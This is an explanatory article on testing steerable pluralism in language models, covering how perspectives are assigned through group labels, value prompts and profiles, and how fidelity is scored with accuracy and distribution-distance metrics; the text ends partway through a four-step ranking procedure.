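# Steerable pluralism: testing whether AI models adopt assigned values and group opinions

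## What steerable pluralism is and why it is tested

Steerable pluralism is a language model's ability to give answers that faithfully reflect an assigned perspective. The perspective may be that of a demographic group or a political camp, or it may be a single value such as respect for tradition. Researchers mostly test this ability by prompting the model with a question and a text that assigns the perspective, then comparing the answer with evidence about what people with that perspective think.

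In 2002–3, for example, the European Social Survey asked people how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they like. A tester can put this statement to a model in three prompts. The first contains only the statement and the answer options, and the reply records the model's default behavior. The second adds a line telling the model to answer as a resident of Portugal. The third instead tells it to answer as someone to whom tradition matters a great deal. The added line is the condition, and each condition needs a human reference, which is human evidence to compare the model's answer with. For the Portuguese resident, the reference is what Portuguese respondents said. For the traditionalist, it comes from the more than 35,000 respondents who judged the statement and also completed a values scale. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, reports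 that people who gave priority to tradition and conformity were less favorable to the statement, and people who gave priority to universalism or hedonism were more favorable. A model that answers as a traditionalist should therefore agree less than one that answers as a universalist.

Movement is any change from the model's default answer that the condition causes, and fidelity is agreement with the human reference. A model can show a lot of movement with very little fidelity. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The comment attacked old men who make laws about women's bodies. With no profile in the prompt, the model put 52% of its probability on the second most offensive option and none on "not offensive at all". With a woman's profile, it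 put 84% on "not offensive at all". Of the four women who rated the same comment, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the model's answer with the woman's profile gets 0.67 against those four ratings, and the same formula gives about 0.64 for its default answer. The profile therefore moved the most likely answer three steps but raised fidelity by only about 0.03. The man's profile did better, raising the match with four male raters from about 0.76 to 0.91. Four raters are far too few to judge a model by, but the example shows why a tester has to measure both movement and fidelity.

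### The definition

The usual definition of steerable pluralism has three parts. It comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a common vocabulary for describing AI systems meant to serve people with different values.

Let $A$ be a set of steering attributes, the perspectives we want a model to be able to reflect. Members of $A$ can be cultures, schools of political or philosophical thought, or particular values, and a member can combine several attributes. A response $y$ to a query $x$ faithfully reflects an attribute $a \in A$ if $y$ is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. A model $\mathcal{M}$ is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if, for any $x$ and any $a \in A$, the conditioned model $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ produces a response that faithfully reflects $a$.

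Under this definition, a model is steerable only with respect to $A$, a list of attributes that someone has to write. Sorensen and colleagues remark that we may want to disallow some attributes, but they leave the choice open. It also matters for testing whether a response must be "consistent with" an attribute or "follow from" it, because the second standard is much stricter. Agreeing that gay people should live as they like is consistent with valuing tradition (plenty of traditionalists agree), but it hardly follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues also note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a named population still disagree with one another, so the two kinds of attribute may need different measures.

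Later work has made the definition more specific so that it can be tested. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a multiple-choice task in which the model is given a scenario, a target perspective and a list of candidate responses, and must pick the response that best reflects the target. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) also test how strongly a response expresses a value. Their prompts pair each value $a_i$ with an intensity $\lambda_i$, and a model is steerable if its response, when measured for that value, comes out near $\lambda_i$. This is harder, since a model might shift every answer in the right direction and still be unable to distinguish mild concern for security from an obsession with it.

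### Two other kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe steerable pluralism alongside two other properties. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinion, presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton test checks that the reply covers the supported positions, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. A distributional test checks that, if half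 of residents want broad expansion, the model picks it about half the time. A steerability test gives the model a priority, such as access for people with limited mobility, and checks that the reply follows it coherently.

In practice, steerable pluralism overlaps with distributional pluralism, because a group that a model is asked to represent has its own distribution of opinions. Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness test is an example of both. But matching a whole population does not show that a model can be steered to the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani demonstrate this with a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups, but its overall estimate of 50% is correct.

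### Trade-off steerable benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks score a model against one goal. Sorensen and colleagues proposed a "trade-off steerable" kind that rewards a model for serving different goals on request. It starts from a set of objectives $o_1, \dots, o_n$, each of which gives the model a number. A trade-off function $f$ combines these numbers into one score, for example as a weighted sum $w_1 o_1 + \dots + w_n o_n$, or simply by picking out one objective and ignoring the rest. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of trade-off functions in the test, and write $\mathcal{M}_f$ for the model after the tester has steered it toward $f$. The model is steerable to $\mathcal{F}$ if, for each $f$, no other setting of the same model does better on $f$ than $\mathcal{M}_f$ does. One possible total score is

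$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} f(\mathcal{M}_f).$$

Suppose every item is a dilemma with two answers, one that favors tradition and one that favors independence. The first objective is the share of traditional answers, the second is the share of independent ones, and the tester steers the model toward each in turn. A model that ignores the steering gives the same mix both times, so its two scores always sum to 1, however good its values are. For example, if 30% of its answers are traditional, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. A model that gives the requested kind of answer 90% of the time scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

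In the toy case, the sum of the two scores isolates steerability because the objectives conflict completely. When objectives overlap, the sum is not enough on its own, because a capable model that never changes can outscore a weaker one that steers well. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that building a benchmark on trade-off functions means assuming that values can be traded against each other at some rate, which many value pluralists deny because they hold that values are incommensurable.

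In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. In 2025, *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* used two datasets to test steerable pluralism. Value Kaleidoscope contains 218,000 pairs, each matching one of 31,000 scenarios (such as stealing food to feed orphans) with a moral perspective on it (such as the right to life and wellbeing). OpinionQA draws on Pew Research Center opinion surveys of Americans.

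### Why anyone wants a steerable model

The most common reason for testing steerable pluralism is that models' default answers are not neutral. Occhipinti and colleagues ran 23 open-weight models with no profile in the prompt and compared their ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of human raters. Every model came closest to college-educated raters, and most matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between how closely models matched White and Black raters was 0.089 on the similarity scale for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and 0.047 for models that have. There was almost no gap between men and women.

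The mismatch looks larger for values in general. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space as those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The greatest distance between the respondents of any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92% of the gap, in squared distance, came from the models' average position rather than from how widely their answers spread. The spread was also small, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than any national group.

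The claim that models lean politically seems well supported, but the size of the lean depends a good deal on how one asks. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 prompt variants and 14 languages. Averaged over the variants, most models leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. But the wording of the instruction, the language and the answer format all shifted the result considerably. Random answering in this design lands in the exact center, so a small model that looks centrist may not be responding to the content at all. A lean also doesn't amount to an ideology. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues in which most models favored particular policies without showing a consistent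 outlook across policy areas.

Steering offers a remedy that does not require anyone to decide what the right default would be. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model aligned so heavily to one outlook that it cannot adopt another is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. They also want steering for customization, for example in writing assistance or mental-health support. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization, or fitting a model to one user, as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement among many people.

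The last reason to test steerable pluralism is simulation. If a model could answer the way many different people would, researchers could try out survey questions or study social systems without recruiting anyone. So far, models are a poor substitute for respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on AI "digital twins" of respondents, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion badly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

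### Schwartz's ten values

Many tests that steer models toward values use the ten values in Schwartz's theory, each defined by the goal it motivates. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, and the table lists them in that order, so the last value in the table is next to the first on the circle.

| Value | Goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
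| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would harm others or break social norms | Conservation |
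| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Adjacent values on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence, while self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. People differ greatly in which values they put first, but Schwartz found evidence for the same pattern of conflicts in samples from 67 nations. The circle is a continuum, so dividing it into ten values is partly a convenience. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* notes that a refined version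 divides it into 19.

Testers can use the circle to check whether steering worked. If an attitude is most strongly linked to one value, its link to the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. A model steered toward power should therefore also express somewhat more achievement and less universalism. If it does not, it is probably responding to the word "power" rather than the value. The circle also limits which combinations of values a tester can reasonably request. People do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times (Schwartz, 2022), so there may be no faithful way to express both strong power and strong universalism in one short answer.

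### The same change, scored two ways

Developers often assign a perspective through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that gives the model standing instructions. Sometimes the model refuses the task. A refusal earns no credit on a steerability test, though it may be the correct response on a safety test. Kim and colleagues record both refusals and steerability to see how the two relate.

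*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) reports what is in form a steerability test. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and scored each model's replies from 1, strong rejection of the restriction, to 5, strong endorsement. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a prompt casting it as a staunch defender of individual rights, and with a prompt casting it as a staunch defender of government authority. Their "steerability score" is the difference between a model's highest and lowest average scores across these three conditions. In English it came to 3.10 across models, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B moved the most, from 2.27 by default, the second-lowest endorsement, to close to 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude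 Sonnet 4 moved the least, and its score stayed at 2.4 in that same role.

Samway and colleagues call this movement "susceptibility" and describe Claude's result as robust resistance. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, Gemma does better than Claude. Someone who puts government authority above all else would presumably endorse most of these restrictions, so Gemma's answers reflect the attribute and Claude's do not. The experiment cannot settle which reading is right, because it compares the two personas with each other and not with people who hold those views. A model that changes its expressed values on request scores well on a steerability test but may lose points on a safety test for the same change. Which score is appropriate for a given answer depends on whether that perspective belonged in $A$.

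## How a perspective is assigned to the model

A condition can be as short as the name of a group or as long as a record of someone's past judgments. When it is short, the model must infer most of the perspective from associations it learned in training, so a steering test mostly measures whether those associations are right. The invented prompts below all assign a perspective on the same survey question: "Do you favor or oppose more police cameras in public places?" The four answers run from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

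### Group labels

The thinnest condition is a group label. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA out of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, and wrote their labels in three formats. For people aged 65 or older, the formats would look something like this:

| Format | Invented prompt, placed before the camera question |
|---|---|
| QA (a previous question and answer) | What is your age? A. 18–29. B. 30–49. C. 50–64. D. 65 or older. Answer: D. |
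| BIO (a biography) | Describe your age in your own words. Answer: I am over 65. |
| PORTRAY (an instruction) | Answer the next question as if you were 65 or older. |

All three give the model a single fact. Even the "biography" is only a free-text answer to one question, such as which party the person supports. The model has to supply the rest, including what older Americans think about crime, police and privacy, and how much they disagree with one another.

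Asking a model to play a member of a group can also produce caricature, where the model's answers exaggerate the group's internal agreement or its difference from other groups. For example, if 60% of older people favor the cameras, a model that portrays a typical older person will favor them every time, which makes the group look unanimous.

Santurkar and colleagues steered models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. For each question, they counted only the format that brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This is a fair test of whether any of the formats works, but it overstates how well a user could steer the models, because a user without the survey results can't know which format to pick for each question.

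A group label is more useful for deciding whose answers to collect. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a label identifies a group without explaining why its members hold their beliefs, and that its meaning can shift between surveys. They would use labels to define and audit a reference population, without assuming that the group has one canonical view.

### A value and its strength

The prompts in VALUEFLOW, by Kim and colleagues, need not mention a group at all. Each one gives a value one of four strengths: strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values. For example:

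> You are a person who strongly values the safety and stability of society.

Kim and colleagues replace each value's name with its definition, which presumably makes a model less likely to react to a loaded word such as "power". They cover 32 values from four frameworks: Schwartz's theory, a theory of moral foundations, a list of duties and a list of human rights.

The model receives only one priority, so it has to infer what that priority implies for police cameras and invent the rest of the person, who might value security and still distrust the police. This is harder with negative steering, which means instructing a model to reject a value. Someone who ranks security last among Schwartz's ten values may still prefer to be safe. A prompt to *strongly reject* safety describes a different person, perhaps a thrill-seeker or a saboteur, and the model has to choose which.

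A value profile is a set of values, each with a strength. Kim and colleagues also built profiles for 22 OpinionQA groups, using 5% of the data. They scored how strongly each answer option expresses each value, then weighted the scores by how often the group actually chose the option and how relevant the option was to the value. On average, these profiles predicted a group's most common answer slightly better than the group's label did. But one of the scalings they describe mixes a group's score with its percentile rank among the groups. Two groups with nearly identical scores can then get very different scaled scores, so the assigned profiles could caricature the groups.

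### Sample texts

Kim and colleagues can also leave the value unnamed and show the model things that a person who holds it might say:

> This person wrote or agreed with these statements: "Our street needs better lighting." "I sleep better since we changed the locks." "The night patrols should have started years ago."

Three texts for each prompt come from a database that scores every text from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). Texts scoring above 7 represent "strongly values" and those between 3 and 7 represent "slightly values", with matching bands for negative scores.

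The model now has some evidence about the person, but it must infer which value they hold and how strongly before it can apply that value. A few sentences rarely single out one value. One of the published prompts lists introducing a wealth tax, reporting people who park illegally and joining a union, and the person it describes could care most about equality, fairness or following rules. The database also treats firing people who refuse a vaccine as mild opposition to justice, though someone might support the firings to protect coworkers.

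It is also unclear whether the model should speak as itself or as the person. In Kim and colleagues' sample replies, some models answer as the person and others predict what the person would do. Claude Sonnet 4 declines to infer anyone's values from isolated statements.

### A group's answers to similar questions

If a survey has already asked a group about related matters, a tester can put the results in the prompt. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared a group label alone with a label plus five such questions, each with the group's real distribution of answers. This is few-shot steering, because the prompt contains a few worked examples. A shortened version, with invented figures, might read:

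> Estimate how people aged 65 or older would answer the question about police cameras. Here is how they answered similar questions. Should police use facial recognition at public events? Yes 62%, no 38%. Do you worry about crime where you live? Often 31%, sometimes 44%, never 25%.

Opinion surveys often include near-duplicates of a question, so a model shown one as an example could copy its figures. To prevent this, Meister and colleagues first found the ten questions closest in meaning to the target, then kept the five with the most distinct answer distributions.

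These examples show how divided the group is on related issues, but the model must still estimate how far those opinions carry over to cameras, which is more extrapolation than recall. Examples brought every model except GPT-3.5 closer to the groups' real answers and also helped human crowd workers on the same task.

The examples help most when the label triggers a stereotype. Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, and had five models estimate Democrats' answers. Given only the party label, the models estimated that 25% of Democrats were "very likely" to read a book and 13% were "very unlikely". The real figures were 12% and 33%. Giving the models real answers to similar questions reduced this gap considerably.

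The drawback is that the method requires an existing survey of the group, so it is least useful for groups that surveys miss. A good score under this condition also shows that a model can use evidence about a group, but not that it already knew the group's opinions.

### Value profiles written from a person's judgments

The richest conditions describe one person. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, represent people by short written descriptions of the values behind their judgments. A profile might read:

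> This person wants visible order in public places and trusts the police to keep it. They accept some loss of privacy to prevent crime. They object to companies that collect personal data.

Sorensen and colleagues infer these profiles from people's past ratings, although people could also write their own. One language model, the encoder, reads a sample of a person's ratings and writes the profile. Another, the decoder, uses the profile to predict that person's answer to a new question. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on data from half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half. They did not train the encoder, so that its profiles would stay in ordinary language instead of becoming a private code.

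To find out how much a description of a person is worth, they measured how far it reduces the decoder's error. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the person's rating and $R$ the description. $H$ is the decoder's average loss on ratings it has not seen, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The usable information in $R$ is

$$I(R) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R),$$

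where a decoder trained without any information about the person supplies the first term. The share of information that a profile $V$ keeps from the examples $E$ behind it is then $I(V)/I(E)$. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's own examples and 0.85 with the profile. The profile has kept 0.15 of a possible 0.20, or 75%.

In all four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of what the decoder could learn from the examples. What it could learn may explain only a small part of why people disagree. The datasets cover political opinion, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgment. In the moral judgment dataset, each "rater" is a value, right or duty, so only three of the four results concern real people.

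A person's own examples carried the most information overall, followed by profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where a full list of a person's demographics beat the profile, mainly because party and ideology predict political opinions well. On the other datasets, demographics added very little. So how informative a demographic label is depends on whether groups differ in their answers to the question. Giving the decoder both the demographics and the profile generally worked best.

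The decoder seems to respond to what the profiles mean. When asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, it put 92% on "moral" under a profile that stressed individual liberty and 3% under one that put the collective good first. When Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini pairs of profiles and pairs of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

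A profile can still be wrong about the person, because different values can lead to the same ratings. Someone who opposes police cameras may prize privacy, distrust the police or resent the cost. If the encoder infers the wrong motive, the profile will give the decoder the wrong basis for predicting the person's view of private doorbell cameras, on which these motives can lead to different opinions.

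The 70% figure also comes from a decoder trained for the task, and an ordinary chat model may use the same profile less effectively. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, makes them worse at steering to subjective judgments.

### Grouping people by their values

Profiles can also be used to group people without demographics. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles at random and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person got the profile that fit them best. People with the same profile form a cluster.

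Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in the toxicity dataset and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight clusters, the decoder did about as well as with individual profiles. Clusters kept less in the hate speech and moral datasets, though still at least 20%.

The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping with at least as many groups. Two clusters beat country on toxicity, and four beat religiosity on hate speech and beat ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison gives the clusters an advantage because a new person joins a cluster based on their own earlier ratings, but a demographic group based only on their answer to a background question. It also uses only one demographic question at a time.

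In OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. The toxicity clusters separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it. This split cut across every demographic group, so no demographic label would have conveyed it to a model.

### Invented people and sampled people

A long condition is not necessarily good evidence. Many tests use a persona, a description of an individual that combines several attributes:

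> Marta is 67 and used to drive a bus. She volunteers at her church, someone broke into her car last spring, and she distrusts the mayor.

If the tester made Marta up, there is no real answer to the camera question to compare with the model's, though a reader can still judge whether the model's answer suits her. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that writing many different personas does not show how common each kind of person is. If 30 of a tester's 100 personas are victims of crime, that share reflects the tester's choices. Matching the personas to a census on age and sex corrects only age and sex, and the opinions still come from the model.

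A sampled persona starts from a real respondent's survey record. The tester can withhold the respondent's answer about cameras, give the model the rest of the record, and compare its prediction with the real answer. If the sample is properly drawn, the tester can also estimate how common an opinion is. Using real records makes errors detectable but doesn't guarantee accurate answers, as Pew's disappointing results with digital twins show.

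### Countries, roles, communities and values

"Answer as a resident of Portugal" and "answer as a police chief" look like the same kind of instruction, but they call for different evidence:

| Target | What unites the people | Possible human reference for the camera question |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Where they live | A representative national survey |
| Role | Responsibilities in a situation | Judgments of police chiefs acting in that capacity |
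| Online community | Shared interests and a choice to join | Judgments of the forum's members |
| Value | A priority, with no membership | Answers of people who rank security highly, or ratings of how well a reply expresses it |

People within a country disagree, so a model that repeats the dominant national norm may misrepresent a large minority. A role can require someone to set personal preferences aside. For example, a police chief who privately dislikes cameras may still recommend them. People choose to join online communities, so we can learn little about internet users in general from a privacy forum, and its most active members may not even represent the rest of the forum.

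When the model is assigned a value, the reference depends on what the tester means by that value. People who rank security highly will disagree about cameras, and a faithful simulation of them should include that disagreement. If the tester only wants a reply that expresses concern for security, one well-argued answer can be enough. The tester has to choose between these readings before scoring, since the same reply could pass under one and fail under the other.

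## How faithfulness is scored

When a model is assigned a group's opinions, testers can usually score it by the distance between its answer percentages and the group's survey percentages. If it is assigned a value instead, they more often have to judge how strongly a reply expresses that value.

Suppose a survey asks older residents whether their city should have more police cameras, about the same number, or fewer. Of those who answer, 70% say more, 20% the same and 10% fewer, written as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Two models each answer (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) by default. When told to answer as an older resident, Model A gives (0.95, 0.05, 0) and Model B gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

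### Accuracy on the most common answer

The simplest score checks whether the model's likeliest answer is also the group's most common one. Let $P_H(y \mid q)$ be the share of the group that chose answer $y$ to question $q$, and $P_M(y \mid q)$ the model's share. Over a set of questions $Q$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y P_M(y \mid q) = \arg\max_y P_H(y \mid q)\right],$$

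where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues used this score to compare value profiles with group labels. In the camera example, the default answer misses, Model A gets the point and Model B misses.

Accuracy is easy to interpret, and it works even when a model will give only one answer. But it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a 99 to 1 split. When the split is close, the majority answer in the survey may not be the group's true majority answer, and a model that predicts the percentages almost perfectly can still get no credit for the question.

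Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model portrays a group as unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. They point out that comparing only majority answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it had collapsed their disagreements into one view.

### Distances between answer distributions

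Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The default's distance from the group is half of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.40. Model A's distance is 0.25 and Model B's is 0.60. Model A is therefore closer to the group than the default is, but it leaves out the tenth of the group that wants fewer cameras. A cruder model that always answered "more cameras" would also beat the default, with a distance of 0.30. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that testers report what happens to uncommon answers alongside any overall distance.

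Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero to an answer that the first one includes. Using the average avoids this because $M$ is nonzero wherever $P$ or $Q$ is. With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 to 1. Some papers use another base or report the square root, so their figures may not be comparable. Model A reduces this divergence by about a fifth, from 0.122 to 0.098, but reduces total variation by more than a third, because Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes an answer that has dropped to zero more heavily.

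Neither measure takes the order of the answers into account. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that every human answers with "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" are equally wrong by total variation. They therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps. For $N$ ordered answers it is

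$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|,$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the total share of the first $k$ answers. The default's distance from the group is |0.3 − 0.7| + |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.6. Dividing by $N-1$, the greatest possible distance, gives 0.30, and subtracting that from 1 gives an "alignment" of 0.70.

This calculation treats neighboring answers as equally far apart, which may not match how respondents see the options. It also works only with ordered answers, so Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and place a final option such as "neither" at the mean position of the others.

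The table adds Model C, whose errors are those of Model A with the signs reversed:

| Answers | Most common answer correct? | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | No | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.300 |
| Model A (0.95, 0.05, 0) | Yes | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.175 |
| Model B (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | No | 0.60 | 0.365 | 0.600 |
| Model C (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) | Yes | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.175 |

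Model A overstates the group's agreement and Model C understates it, yet they tie on three of the four scores. To separate such cases, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also reports the difference in standard deviation between the model's answers and the group's. With the camera answers numbered 1 to 3, the standard deviation is 0.66 for the group, 0.22 for Model A and 0.77 for Model C. Model A's large negative difference (−0.45) is a sign of caricature.

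### Differences between groups

A tester who scores one group at a time can't see whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this for countries. For each question they average the countries' answer distributions into a center $\bar{p}_q$, then compute how far the countries lie from it:

$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{c \in C} JS(p_{c,q}, \bar{p}_q).$$

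The score is the model's $CD$ divided by the human $CD$. A score below 100% means the model understates the differences between countries, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them.

To see how much of this flattening an ordinary distance measure would detect, Chae and colleagues took real World Values Survey answers and moved each country 20% of the way to the center. This left 62% of the divergence between countries. But it introduced a Jensen–Shannon error of only 0.5% of the median error of the models they tested, too small to notice in the usual score. When they tested real models, the prompting method that most often came closest to individual countries also flattened the differences between them the most.

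The ratio also fails to detect when a model swaps two countries' answers. The divergence stays the same, so the score is a perfect 100%. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking direction too, such as whether the model puts the countries in the right order.

### Distance before and after steering

All of these distances describe where the model ended up. To find out whether the condition helped, Wu and Bodhwani propose subtracting the distance after steering from the distance before:

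$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g).$$

Here $P_0$ is the default distribution, $P_{s=g}$ is the distribution when the prompt assigns group $g$, $P_H^g$ is the group's own distribution, and $D$ is any of the distances above. With total variation as $D$, Model A scores 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15 and Model B scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

Movement, $D(P_0, P_{s=g})$, is a different quantity, calculated without any human data. Model B moved 0.40, exactly the distance it needed to match the group, but in the wrong direction. Model A overshot, so it moved 0.65 but ended up only 0.15 closer to the group. If we scored only movement, both models would look very steerable.

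$\Delta_g$ depends heavily on how far the model starts from the group. A model whose default is 0.05 from a group can gain at most 0.05, while one that starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.40 gains 0.20 and is still a poor match. Testers should therefore report the final distance too. A gain can also be unrelated to the assigned group. If any persona makes a model less certain, its answers may move closer to those of most groups. A tester can rule this out by assigning the wrong group and checking that the gain disappears.

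### Keeping the best of three prompts

Recall that Santurkar and colleagues wrote each group label in three formats and kept the one that worked best for each question. Their steerability score for model $m$ and group $G$ is

$$S_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{c \in \{\text{QA, BIO, PORTRAY}\}} \left[1 - \frac{W(D_m(q;c), D_G(q))}{N_q-1}\right],$$

where $D_m(q;c)$ is the model's answer distribution under format $c$, $D_G(q)$ is the group's, and $N_q$ is the number of answers to the question.

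Taking the highest score among the three formats for each question inflates the model's overall score, even if the labels give it no useful information. For example, if the default alignment is 0.75 on every question and each format randomly raises or lowers it by 0.05, no format helps on average. But all three lower it on only one question in eight, so the overall score is about 0.79. The default score isn't inflated this way because it uses only one result per question.

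A fairer version would choose one format using half of the questions and score it on the other half. But the bias favors the models, so it can't explain why Santurkar and colleagues found only modest gains from steering.

### Steerability indices

Some benchmarks measure how far a model moves along a scale instead of its distance from a group. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, used statements written to express a trait or its opposite. To steer a model toward agreeableness, for instance, they listed a few agreeable statements in the system prompt as principles the model abides by. They then showed the model other statements, both agreeable and disagreeable, and asked whether it would say each one.

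From the yes and no answers they estimated a profile, which is a probability distribution for how likely the model is to answer in the trait's direction. Answers count for more when the dataset's label for the statement is more certain. Let $p$ be the default profile, $p_k^+$ the profile after $k$ steering statements, and $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ the profiles of a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. The positive steerability index is

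$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)},$$

and the negative index swaps the two directions. Both run from −1 to 1, and a minus sign means the model moved away from the requested end.

Like Wu and Bodhwani's formula, this one subtracts the distance after steering from the distance before. But its target is an extreme, and it uses no human data. A model gets the top score by agreeing with every agreeable statement and rejecting every disagreeable one, which few agreeable people would do, so the best possible result is a caricature. Miehling and colleagues say they did not study caricature.

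The index also depends on how much room a model's default leaves for steering. To simplify, suppose each profile is one number, the chance of an agreeable answer. A model that moves from 0.8 to 1 scores only 0.2, because the denominator is the whole scale. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when steered the other way, it scores 0.5, even though it complied fully in the first case and only partly in the second. Miehling and colleagues call the available room "steering capacity". Readers need to see it next to the index to tell a resistant model from one that had little room to move.

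### Ranking a reply against calibrated texts

Free-text replies have no percentages to compare, so testers often ask another language model to rate them. That model might rate how strongly a reply supports the value of security, on a scale from −10 to +10. Kim and colleagues found these ratings unstable and replaced them with rankings of each reply against the texts in their database, which already have scores.

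The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw five texts from the database for the value in question, spread from strong opposition to strong support.
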